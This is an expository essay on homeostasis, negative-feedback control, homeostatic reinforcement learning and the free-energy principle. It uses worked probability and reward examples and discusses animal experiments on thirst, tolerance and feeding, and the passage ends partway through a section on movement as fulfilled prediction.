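# Homeostasis, the free-energy principle and action as the reduction of distance from an expected state

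## What do "expected state" and "displacement" mean?

A healthy human body keeps its core temperature close to 37 °C whether the room is cold or hot. When the temperature rises, the skin flushes, sweat evaporates and the metabolism slows; when it drops, the body shivers, secretes adrenaline and raises its hairs to trap a layer of air. W. Ross Ashby, the British cyberneticist who catalogued these reactions in *Design for a Brain* (1952), treated them as clear cases of homeostasis, the maintenance of an internal variable within a range by processes that counteract deviations. He did not distinguish such reflexes from outward behaviour. An antelope that searches for a river, travels to it and finds a way down to drink is correcting the water content of its blood, just as a thirsty fish does by swallowing.

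Homeostatic theories generalise from these cases and describe an organism's action as closing the gap between its present state and one that its regulation maintains. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, restates this idea in terms of probability. In the general form given in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021), the principle is that an observer can construe a system as minimising a quantity called variational free energy if the system stays statistically distinct from its environment and keeps up a steady pattern of states. On both accounts, action reduces displacement from an expected state. But "expected" and "displacement" each have more than one meaning, and much of the dispute over these theories depends on which meaning a writer intends.

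### Set points and the limits of life

Claude Bernard, the nineteenth-century French physiologist, held that a free, independent life depends on a stable internal environment. Walter Cannon, an American physiologist, coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, points out that Cannon chose the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because internal conditions vary within a range. Ashby added a geometrical picture, in which an animal survives as long as its "essential variables" stay inside a definite region of the space of possible states.

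Homeostasis usually works through negative feedback, a loop in which a deviation triggers changes that oppose it. Billman divides the loop into a controlled variable, a sensor that measures it, a comparator that checks the measurement against a desired value (the set point), and effectors that push the variable back. A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 18 °C registers an error of two degrees and switches on the furnace. According to *Background compensation revisited*, researchers had come to doubt by the end of the 1980s that single loops with fixed set points could explain all of homeostasis.

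A system can usually survive missing a set point, but it must stay within its viability set, the set of states in which it continues to exist as that system. By Ashby's figures for blood glucose, the tissues starve below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows above about 0.18 per cent. The adrenal glands respond when the concentration falls under about 0.07 per cent, while the animal is still inside these limits.

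McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, define the set exactly. A constraint function assigns "true" or "false" to every state of the organism, the viability region contains the states marked true, and death occurs where a trajectory reaches the boundary while still heading outwards. Some starting states inside the region lead to a stable regime, and others lead to the boundary. This strict definition also deals with a puzzle in Ashby's version. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asked his students how an essential variable can leave its bounds without killing the animal and, if it can, in what sense it is essential. McShaffrey and Beer in effect reserve the boundary for death and count everything short of it, including dying, as part of life. Ashby's "physiological limits" were looser, since his kitten that walks too close to the fire has left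 the normal range for skin temperature but is still alive.

### Probability and surprisal

The free-energy principle uses a probability distribution where Ashby uses a region. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. In a simple model, with illustrative numbers throughout, core temperature, x, is in range with probability 0.9 and too high with probability 0.1. The brain has no direct access to x. It receives a signal, y, from a warmth sensor that fires with probability 0.9 when the temperature is too high and, because sensors are noisy, with probability 0.2 when it is not.

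Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hidden state once an observation has come in:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of the state before the signal arrives. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of the signal given the state, and p(x | y) is the posterior. If the sensor fires, the posterior probability of overheating is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third.

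Prior and likelihood together make up a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

In the example, "overheated and firing" has a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016) explains that the model is called generative because one can draw a state from the prior, feed it into the likelihood and obtain a simulated sensation.

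The denominator of Bayes' rule, p(y), is the probability of the signal under the whole model, whatever its cause. Its negative logarithm is the surprisal of the observation:

S(y) = −ln p(y)

A firing sensor, with p(y) = 0.27, has a surprisal of 1.31, and a silent one has a surprisal of 0.31. Surprisal is a technical quantity and doesn't imply a feeling of surprise. Computing p(y) is easy here because the sum covers only two hidden states. A brain would have to sum over every possible cause of its sensations, so Friston's theory uses variational free energy, an upper bound on surprisal that is easier to compute.

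Averages over many observations involve two distributions, because the outcomes may follow one while a model scores them by another. Let q be the model's distribution (0.27 for firing, 0.73 for silence) and p the actual frequencies in a heatwave, when the sensor fires nine times in ten. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from p and scored by q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

It comes to 0.9 × 1.31 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 1.21. Some of that is unavoidable, since even a model that matched the heatwave exactly would average 0.33, the entropy of p. The remainder is the KL divergence, a non-negative, asymmetric measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

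D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Here it equals 0.88. With p and q swapped it would be 1.13, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The gap closes if the model adapts to the heatwave, which moves q towards p, or if the animal finds shade, which moves p back towards q, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the second.

### Usual, predicted or needed

The expected state may be the state the organism is usually in, the state a model predicts, or the state the organism needs to be in to stay alive and well.

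Writers on free energy often start by defining expected states as the ones an organism usually occupies. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe an organism's phenotype as the collection of states in which it is typically found, so a fish on dry land is in a state of high surprisal and a land animal in the same spot is not. A few pages later, they write that the organism embodies a model that "expects" those states, abstractly and nonconsciously, and that it must bring them about or risk dying. "Expected" now covers what is frequent, what the model predicts and what the organism needs. These three coincide for a healthy fish in a pond, and Stephan and colleagues suggest this is because natural selection tends to remove nervous systems whose built-in priors support survival badly. But selection acted on ancestors in past environments.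 It makes the three likely to agree in a healthy animal, but it doesn't make them the same thing.

In chronic illness, the state a patient is most often in can be far from the state expected under the reflexes' built-in prior. Fatigue is the most frequent symptom of multiple sclerosis, and Stephan and colleagues try to explain it, along with the depression that may follow, as a response to failed regulation. On their theory, the brain holds fixed, precise prior beliefs about the states the body should inhabit. The illness keeps the body away from those states, and the result is "dyshomeostasis", a chronically raised surprisal of signals from inside the body. But the patient is in the ill state on most days, so a distribution fitted to the patient's last five years would assign that state low surprisal.

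Even "what the model predicts" can mean more than one thing, because different layers of the model can predict different states. Stephan and colleagues also posit a higher layer of the brain that monitors regulation and, after enough failure, forms the belief that regulation cannot succeed. That layer forecasts more illness, perhaps correctly, while the reflexes below it still treat health as the reference. Their paper is theoretical, with a small simulation and no patient data, so the mechanism may be wrong, but the readings would still be distinct without it.

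The state an organism needs can differ from its usual and predicted states, even when those two agree. If the built-in prior drifted until the reflexes defended a damaging blood pressure, that pressure would be usual and predicted, and its surprisal would be low, but the arteries would go on deteriorating. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) makes the general point with entropy. Only a tiny fraction of an organism's possible states are viable. The paper cites an estimate that, for every living arrangement of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium, there are on the order of 2 to the power of 46,000,000 possible arrangements. An organism that wandered widely over its possible states would therefore almost certainly be dead, so low entropy is necessary for staying viable. It is not sufficient, because a distribution can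 be narrow but concentrated on states that aren't viable, as it is for a corpse that has cooled to room temperature.

### Distance and improbability

In the homeostatic tradition, displacement is the distance from a set point or range. For a set point m, it is the deviation x − m, usually squared so that too hot and too cold both count. For a range, it is zero inside the range and grows with distance from the nearest edge. When there are several variables, the body's state is a point in a space with one dimension for each variable. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's motivation as the distance from that point to the set point. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their theory.

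In the free-energy tradition, a state's displacement from the expected one is its improbability under a specified probability distribution. This measure can disagree badly with distance from the mean. If a hibernating mammal spends half the year at 37 °C and half at 5 °C, its mean temperature is 21 °C, which it only passes through while cooling and warming. At 21 °C the animal is at zero distance from its mean but in one of its least probable states.

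There is one case in which the measures line up, and much of the traffic between the two traditions passes through it. Let the distribution be a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with its mean m at the set point and a standard deviation s. Taking the negative logarithm of its density gives

−ln p(x) = (x − m)² / (2s²) + ½ ln(2πs²)

The second term does not contain x. Surprisal is therefore the squared deviation multiplied by a scale factor and shifted by a constant, and for a fixed s whatever reduces one reduces the other. With m = 37 °C and s = 0.5 °C, the first term is 0 at 37 °C, 2 at 38 °C and 8 at 39 °C. With s = 0.25 °C it already reaches 8 at 38 °C. (For a continuous variable p(x) is a density, which can exceed one, so the total can even be negative. Only differences in surprisal between states matter.)

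Stephan and colleagues build their account of homeostatic reflexes on this identity. They define the set point as the mean of a prior belief and use the belief's variance to represent the homeostatic range, which is very tight for blood oxygen and wider for blood pressure. The precision, 1/s², therefore determines how vigorously the body corrects a given deviation, with stronger corrections for variables that it must keep within a narrow range.

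Most penalties on deviation can be converted into probability distributions. For a penalty d(x), one sets p(x) proportional to e^(−d(x)), provided that e^(−d(x)) has a finite total over all x. If an engineer designs a thermostat to penalise squared error around 20 °C, the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with its mean at 20 °C, but writing down that prior changes nothing in the thermostat. So if a body corrects its deviations as though it were minimising surprisal, that is no extra evidence that it contains a probability distribution, since it may only have a set point.

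The Gaussian also describes a set point better than it describes survival. Its surprisal rises smoothly and no value marks death, whereas a viability set has a boundary. A flat distribution over the viable range has that boundary, with infinite surprisal beyond it, but it gives every viable state the same surprisal. An organism guided by surprisal alone would then have no reason to correct anything until it had already left the viable range.

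This raises three questions. The first is whether the organism minimises a distance from a set point, the surprisal of its present signals, a bound on that surprisal, or a divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The second is who or what holds the expectation. It could be a reflex arc, the whole animal, or a scientist who has fitted a distribution to the animal's behaviour, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that in their framework the scientist chooses the measure of viability. The third is whether the organism infers anything. Ashby later proved a theorem with Roger Conant that many read as showing that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Corcoran and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the free-energy principle, concede in a footnote that describing a system as minimising free energy does not guarantee that it carries out any such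 computation. They leave open whether the principle is a useful heuristic or a claim about what organisms do.

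## How does homeostatic regulation turn a deviation into action?

The simplest regulators turn a deviation into action without inferring anything. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a set point, and uses the difference, called the error, to control the heating. The cycle repeats because the heat changes the next reading and therefore the error. Designs differ in how they use the error to control the heating.

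An on-off controller runs the heater at full power when the room is too cold and switches it off when the room is too warm. If both switches happened at 20 °C, the heater would rapidly turn on and off, so engineers leave a gap, for example by switching it on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Inside the gap, the correct action depends on whether the heater is already running, so the controller stores that as one bit of memory alongside the two thresholds. The temperature keeps drifting up and down between the thresholds.

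A proportional controller sets the heater's power to the error multiplied by a fixed number, the gain. Suppose it is 10 °C outdoors, a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and the heater supplies 400 watts per degree of error. With a set point of 20 °C, the room settles at 18 °C, where it gains and loses 800 watts. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the heater supplies no heat when the error is zero. If the outdoor temperature falls to 0 °C, the room settles at 16 °C, so an observer who saw only the steady temperature would guess the set point wrong. The controller stores its set point and gain but keeps no record of past errors.

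Integral control removes that leftover error. The controller adds up the error over time and sets the heater's power according to the total. While the room is below 20 °C, the total and the heat both increase, and the system settles only when the error is zero. By then the total has reached the value that supplies the 1,000 watts the room loses at 20 °C. The controller has to store this total, and that can cause problems. If an open window keeps the room below 20 °C when the heater is already at its maximum, the total keeps growing and the room overheats once the window is shut. The total also varies with the outdoor temperature, which the controller never measures. This is one reason people disagree about whether a regulator must contain a model of its surroundings.

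Each of these controllers turns a reading, plus at most one remembered quantity, into an output. It doesn't need to use probabilities or compare possible causes of the reading. An engineer may well use a probability model of the sensor's noise to choose a good gain, but the controller only has to store the gain.

### Controlling what is sensed

Strictly speaking, a thermostat regulates its own reading, so a candle under the sensor keeps the heater off while the room freezes. William Powers, an American control theorist, built a general theory of behaviour on this fact in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). According to his perceptual control theory, an animal varies its actions to keep what it perceives close to a reference value. A driver in gusty wind moves the steering wheel constantly, but the view of the lane through the windscreen hardly changes. The wheel movements counteract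 the gusts, so they can't be predicted from the driver's intentions alone.

Powers arranged such loops in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher loop is the set point of a lower one. For Ashby's thirsty antelope, a loop that controls the water content of the blood could set a target for the perceived distance to the river, and the loop that controls this distance could set targets for the position of the legs. Powers based the system on a set of physiological variables with inherited reference values. In his theory of learning, when these variables stay away from their reference values for long, the animal's other loops start to change at random, and the changes stop once the deviation shrinks.

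He also proposed a test of what an animal controls. The experimenter disturbs a candidate variable and checks whether it moves less than physics alone would predict. Because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, the experimenter must also show that the animal's own action opposes the disturbance, and that the opposition disappears when the animal can no longer sense the variable. The test would identify the proportional thermostat as a controller even though it never reaches 20 °C.

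### Acting before the deviation

Feedback starts a correction only after an error appears and continues it until the error is gone. Both cause problems when the correction takes effect late. Suppose an animal is short of six units of water, drinks one unit a minute, and absorbs each unit into its blood ten minutes after swallowing it. If it drinks until its blood is back to normal, it stops at minute 16, after drinking 16 units instead of six. Drinking more slowly would reduce the excess but keep the animal dehydrated for longer.

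The delay in this example is realistic. Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, report that a mouse's blood becomes measurably more dilute only 10 to 15 minutes after it begins to drink. They recorded from neurons that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. In thirsty mice the activity of these neurons dropped as soon as a water bowl appeared in the cage, before the first sip. The response grew over the course of training, so the mice had learned it. When the team silenced a region at the front of the hypothalamus, the early drop vanished, although the mice still drank. (Silencing also lowered the neurons' activity before the bowl arrived, which left less room for a drop.)

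Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined the word "allostasis" in 1988 for this predictive regulation, which acts or shifts its targets before a deviation occurs. It doesn't always require a cue such as a bowl. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* describes a pathway from the brain's daily clock to a region that senses blood concentration, and links this pathway to thirst that arises before the body needs water.

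A regulator can anticipate deviations in two ways that can look identical from outside. An animal that warms up before a cold spell may have raised its temperature set point, or it may have kept the old one and learned that a little extra warmth now prevents a large drop later. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the second mechanism is enough to produce much of what physiologists call allostasis.

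### Reward as a fall in drive

A feedback loop can prompt a hungry animal to eat, but the animal must still learn where the food is and which lever to press for it. The American psychologist Clark Hull linked need to learning in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). He proposed that a bodily need creates a drive, and that an action that reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s but then faced conflicting evidence. Animals eat before they are short of anything. They work for money-like tokens and for lights that signal food, neither of which reduces a need. Nutrients injected into a vein do little to reward a hungry animal, even though they reduce the need as well as a meal does.

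Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt Hull's idea with tools from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns through trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the body. The drive D measures how far the internal state h lies from the set point h*, summed over all the regulated variables:

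D = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

With n = m = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that follows it:

r = D(t) − D(t+1)

Suppose a single variable has a set point of 10, each meal adds three units, and the drive is the squared deviation (n = 2, m = 1). An animal that starts at 4 has a drive of 36. The first meal raises the variable to 7 and reduces the drive to 9, so the reward is 27. The second raises it to 10 and reduces the drive to zero, so the reward is 9. The third raises it to 13 and returns the drive to 9, so the reward is −9. The same meal becomes less rewarding as the animal fills up, and eventually becomes punishing.

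The same numbers produce risk aversion. At 4, a guaranteed meal of three units is worth 27, but an even chance of six units or nothing is worth half of 36, or 18, although the average amount of food is the same. Competition between needs requires a different setting, with n > m > 1. If n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that removes a food deficit of three units is worth 9 to an animal with no other need, but about 2.4 to an animal that also has a water deficit of four units. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

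Learning then spreads these rewards back to the events that precede them. After each action, the agent moves its stored value for that action part of the way towards what it got, including the stored value of the situation it has reached. A light that reliably precedes food gains value this way without reducing any need, which deals with one of Hull's problems. In its basic form, this kind of learner stores a running average for each action in each situation, not a probability distribution. Keramati and Gutkin equate drive with surprisal by converting the penalty on deviation into a distribution, as described earlier, but the learning rule uses only the drive.

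### Why the path matters

Most reinforcement learners discount the future: they multiply a reward that comes t steps later by g to the power t, where g is a number between 0 and 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with g below 1, the behaviour that collects the most discounted reward is also the behaviour that keeps discounted drive lowest. The proof needs only the definition of reward. Written out, the total is

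[D(0) − D(1)] + g[D(1) − D(2)] + g²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Every later drive appears twice, first as a cost when the animal arrives in that state and then, one step later and so shrunk by a further factor of g, as a gain when it leaves. D(1), for example, is multiplied by −1 + g. Collecting terms gives

total discounted reward = D(0) − (1 − g) × [D(1) + gD(2) + g²D(3) + …]

This holds exactly when the path ends at the set point, where the last drive is zero. The animal can't change D(0), its starting drive, so it can increase the total only by reducing the bracketed term.

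With g = 1 the factor (1 − g) is zero and the bracket drops out. All the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is simply the first drive minus the last. Here are three routes from 4 to 10 in the example above:

| Internal state over time | Total reward, g = 1 | Total reward, g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 10 | 36 | 35.1 |
| 4, 4, 7, 10 | 36 | 31.6 |
| 4, 1, 4, 7, 10 | 36 | 23.9 |

The third animal comes close to starving before it eats, yet without discounting it does just as well as the first. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals discount because reward-seeking would not otherwise protect the body. But this conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent rewarded with −D at every step would avoid the detour without discounting. Over four steps, its rewards would total −9 on the direct route (followed by two steps of rest at the set point) and −126 on the detour.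 The proof therefore shows that discounting is necessary under this definition of reward, which is a weaker claim than that a healthy animal needs it.

The proof also doesn't show how an animal survives while it is still learning. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point, knew nothing and moved one unit at a time. Over a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from it. They suggest this may explain how animals avoid lethal states without having tried them. But when they ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. The drive function doesn't mark the edge of the viability set, and if that edge had been at 50, at least one agent would have died.

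The 2014 model also makes the simplifying assumption that the body doesn't use anything up. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent can reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. In their version, the internal state drifts whenever the agent is idle, and they show that the equivalence still holds in continuous time.

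### Learned warming and untasted water

Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In an experiment published in 1980 by Mansfield and Cunningham, which Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, rats received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue, and the experimenters took their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. It dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

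This was a problem for Hull, because warming up at a normal temperature increases the drive. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that sees the cue can either start a warming response or do nothing, and the ethanol follows an hour later. Warming early causes a small deviation but prevents a much larger one, so it gives a better discounted total over 24 hours. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, the model reproduces the learning and the overshoot on the day without ethanol. Keramati and Gutkin chose the model's parameters and gave it only two actions, so the fit shows that the theory can produce the pattern but doesn't show that rats produce it this way. A better test would be their prediction that an animal will learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth, when a cue signals cold. They contrast this with theories of allostasis in which anticipation is purely a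 reflex.

If animals learn the response from the deviation, an animal that never cools down shouldn't learn it. *The importance of experience in the development of tolerance* reports an experiment in which mice received ethanol once a day for five days, some at room temperature and some in chambers at about 36 °C, which kept the drug from chilling them. On the sixth day all of them received it at room temperature, and the mice from the warm chambers had developed no tolerance. The theory predicts this, but the warm group had also changed surroundings on the test day. *Stimulus Conditions Influencing the Development of Tolerance to Repeated Cold Exposure* reports that a change of context alone disrupts rats' tolerance to cold, so the change of chamber may account for part of the result.

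The second test case is a 1969 experiment on thirst by David McFarland, in which water-deprived animals learned to peck a green key for drinking water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead. One group received the water in the mouth, while the other received the same amount directly in the stomach through a tube. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked it faster and faster, then slowed down as their thirst faded. The second group never adopted the yellow key.

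Keramati and Gutkin explain the difference by proposing that the body's state changes by the actual amount of water, while the reward depends on the animal's estimate of the water's effect, based on taste and texture in the mouth. Water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated effect of zero, so it gives no reward. This also accounts for Hull's problem with intravenous food and explains why rats like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't. Animals that received part of their water by each route stopped taking water after the same total amount, as expected if satiation depends on the body's actual state rather than the estimate.

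Later work complicates the claim that only sensed water can reward. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from dopamine neurons, whose signals the brain uses to learn about rewards, while thirsty mice drank for five minutes. About 22 per cent of the neurons responded to the licking. A second wave of activity, in 39 per cent of the neurons, came about ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was already gone. Water pumped directly into the stomach produced a similar delayed wave. The mice also learned to prefer one fluid to another purely because it rehydrated them better, but they failed to learn this if the team silenced the dopamine neurons after they drank. Something similar happens with food. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes a 1968 study in which hungry rats came to prefer a flavour that had been followed by an infusion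 of eggnog into the stomach.

These results needn't contradict McFarland's, because the mice and rats had a flavour to associate with the later benefit, whereas his animals had nothing in the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin already allow that learning may set the estimate, but their reward equation lacks the delayed signal that would correct a wrong estimate.

### Eating beyond need, and curiosity

In the worked example, a third meal is worth −9, so the animal should refuse it. People and rats often eat such a meal anyway. To model this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for very palatable food, citing evidence that stimulating opioid receptors in the brain's reward circuitry makes animals eat more fat. If T is 12, the third meal is worth 3 and the animal eats it. It refuses the fourth, which is worth −15.

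The bonus T describes overeating more than it explains it, since its size doesn't follow from the theory. Keramati and Gutkin also show that, with a squared drive and meals of size K, adding T has exactly the same effect on behaviour as raising the set point by T/2K or making the animal underestimate its internal state by that amount. An observer therefore couldn't tell from an overeating rat's meals alone whether it has a normal set point but a strong liking for sugar, has a high set point, or underestimates its reserves.

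Some researchers doubt that body weight has a set point. On their "settling point" theory, weight settles where opposing influences balance, much as the room with the proportional heater settled at 18 °C. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can always write down an energy function whose minimum is the settling point and treat that function as the drive. This is true while conditions are fixed, but when the weather changed, the room moved to 16 °C, and an observer who had taken 18 °C as the set point would have been wrong about what happened next. The two descriptions can give the same resting point but different predictions about how the system will respond to a change.

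Preferences can also lag behind needs. Young (1949) found that, for a few days, the same rats held opposite food preferences in the apparatus where they had first trained and in a new maze. Only their choice in the new maze matched their bodily needs. A reinforcement learner could do the same if it kept using values stored before the need changed. This explanation reconciles the theory with Young's result, but it also makes the theory harder to refute with any single choice.

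Needs also differ in how they drive action. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating thirst neurons made sated mice drink at once, with an average of 508 licks against 3 in controls. But an hour of stimulation that ended before water was available had no effect on later drinking. The same treatment of hunger neurons did increase later eating, so the urge to eat outlasted the stimulation. A theory in which motivation depends only on the present deviation cannot explain this lasting urge.

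Curiosity is even harder to explain. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* notes that rats choose between the arms of a maze according to their visual complexity, and it isn't obvious what bodily variable this could correct. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and they list novelty and social contact as open problems. They also acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that curiosity can supplement the theory as a separate internal reward for unexplored situations, which helps the agent find food and water.

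That is a reasonable way to build an agent, but it gives up the claim that all reward comes from a fall in drive. The alternative is to say that animals also regulate novelty around a set point, as they do temperature. Keramati and Gutkin's own reasoning counts against this. They object to defining reward as whatever animals seek, because the definition is circular, and they turn to physiology because body temperature can be measured independently of behavior. Nobody has an equivalent measure for novelty, so inferring its set point from exploration would make the definition circular again.

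## How does the free-energy principle derive action from prediction?

Keramati and Gutkin start from bodily needs and work out how an animal could learn to meet them. Friston started from perception, with models of how the cortex might infer the causes of its sensory signals. In *A free energy principle for the brain*, Friston, Kilner and Harrison (2006) then proposed a wider principle that also covers action. On this account, an animal can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations by revising the predictions, which is perception, or by acting to change the sensations.

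### From survival to surprisal

Friston developed the argument in several papers between 2006 and 2010. An organism can survive in few of its possible states, so its sensory signals must cluster around a few values over its lifetime. Their distribution therefore has low entropy, and entropy is average surprisal. If an animal visits its states in proportion to their probability, an assumption called ergodicity, then low entropy means that surprisal is low on average over time. Friston concluded that a living thing must avoid surprising signals.

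An organism can't keep surprisal low by calculating it, because a signal has too many possible causes. A small image on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away, in any light and at any angle. But the organism does have its signals and its own internal state. Friston proposed that the internal state, such as the firing rates of neurons and the strength of their connections, encodes a "belief" about the hidden causes, meaning a probability distribution that needn't be conscious. From the signal, the belief and a generative model, the organism can compute variational free energy, which is never lower than surprisal. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprisal low too.

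Surprisal depends on the organism's model, so its average is a cross-entropy rather than the entropy of the signals. But cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, so an organism that keeps its average surprisal low still confines itself to a narrow range of signals. The converse does not hold, because an animal living in a monotonous cave could receive a narrow range of signals and still predict them poorly.

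The step from keeping surprisal low to minimising it is weaker. The on-off thermostat keeps a room within its range without minimising the error, and an animal might likewise survive by keeping its surprisal below some limit. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) recalls that when he encountered the free-energy principle as a student, it was still "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations, although Friston had made progress towards them. Millidge and colleagues also call the 2006 version heuristic and distinguish it from a later attempt to ground the principle in physics.

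### Two ways to write free energy

Let x be the hidden state, y the signal and q(x) the belief. Variational free energy is

F = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x, y) )

where the sum runs over the hidden states. The formula needs only the belief and the generative model p(x, y), so nobody has to know p(y) to use it. Replacing p(x, y) with p(x | y) p(y) gives

F = −ln p(y) + D( q(x) ‖ p(x | y) )

The free energy F is surprisal plus the KL divergence from the belief to the exact posterior. Because a KL divergence can't be negative, F is an upper bound on surprisal, and it equals surprisal when the belief is the exact posterior.

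Replacing p(x, y) with p(y | x) p(x) instead gives

F = D( q(x) ‖ p(x) ) − Σ q(x) ln p(y | x)

The divergence, which statisticians call complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The sum after the minus sign is the accuracy, the average log probability that the belief gives to the signal, so free energy is complexity minus accuracy.

Perception changes the belief q but not the signal y. A signal's surprisal is fixed once it arrives, so perception can lower free energy only by reducing the divergence of q from the posterior, usually by increasing complexity to gain accuracy. Action changes y, so it can replace a surprising signal with a less surprising one. The complexity term doesn't contain y, so while q stays fixed, action can lower free energy only by increasing accuracy, which means obtaining signals that q predicts.

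### A cold reading

Suppose an animal's model assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to warm surroundings and 0.1 to cold ones. Its sensor reads "cold" with probability 0.8 in cold surroundings and 0.1 in warm ones. The sensor now reads "cold". The model gave this reading a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so its surprisal is 1.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

If the animal ignores the reading and keeps its prior belief, complexity is zero and F = −(0.9 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.8) = 2.09. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cold should rise from 0.1 to 0.08 / 0.17, or 0.47. Adopting that belief lowers F to 1.77, the lowest value any belief can give for this reading. The animal then moves into the sun until the sensor reads "warm", a reading with a probability of 0.83 under the model. After the animal updates its belief by the same rule, F is 0.19.

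| Reading and belief | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cold", prior belief | 0 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| "Cold", exact posterior | 0.45 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| "Warm", belief not yet updated | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| "Warm", exact posterior | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

(The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

The prior acts as a set point here. If the prior probability of cold had been 0.9, "cold" would have had a surprisal of 0.31 and "warm" 1.31, and the animal would have moved into the shade by the same reasoning. With the original prior, warming only the sensor would have lowered free energy just as much, as with the candle under the thermostat.

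A more accurate sensor can stop the animal from seeking warmth. If the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time in both conditions, a "cold" reading raises the probability of cold to 0.92. An animal that adopts this belief and then acts to make its readings fit it will look for more "cold" readings, because the loss of accuracy is now 0.39 for a "cold" reading and 4.22 for a "warm" one. It stays in the cold, although a warm reading with a matching belief would bring free energy down to 0.11. With the poorer sensor, the belief stayed mixed enough to favour "warm". An agent that updates its belief fully before it acts can therefore get stuck, so the theory has to explain how a prediction lasts long enough for the agent to act on it when the evidence is against it.

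### Predictive coding

Neurons can't work through a table of probabilities for everything an animal might encounter, so Friston needed a simpler calculation. If the distributions are Gaussian and the belief is summarised by a best estimate, μ, free energy reduces to two squared errors:

F = ½ a (y − μ)² + ½ b (μ − m)² + constant

The first error is the gap between the signal and the estimate, and the second is the gap between the estimate and the prior mean, m. The weights a and b are the precisions of the sensor and of the prior. Friston's *The Bayesian brain, free energy and psychopathology* illustrates this with a "Bayesian thermostat", in which perception adjusts the estimated temperature and action adjusts the sensed temperature, both to reduce the same two errors. An ordinary thermostat has only y and m, while the Bayesian one also has an estimate that can move toward either.

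Predictive coding is a scheme for reducing such errors in a hierarchy. Each level sends a prediction to the level below, which subtracts it from its own activity and sends back only the difference, the prediction error. The error corrects the higher level's estimate, and this repeats until the errors are as small as possible. In reading, for example, the meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges. As Millidge and colleagues note, the method began as a way of compressing signals, and researchers had applied it to the brain by 1982, long before anyone connected it with free energy.

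### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) extends predictive coding to movement. Muscles contain stretch sensors called spindles, which signal the muscle's length to the spinal cord. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches, its spindles fire, and motor neurons in the spinal cord make the muscle contract. The reflex cancels a difference between the length the spindles signal and the length the nervous system was set up to receive.

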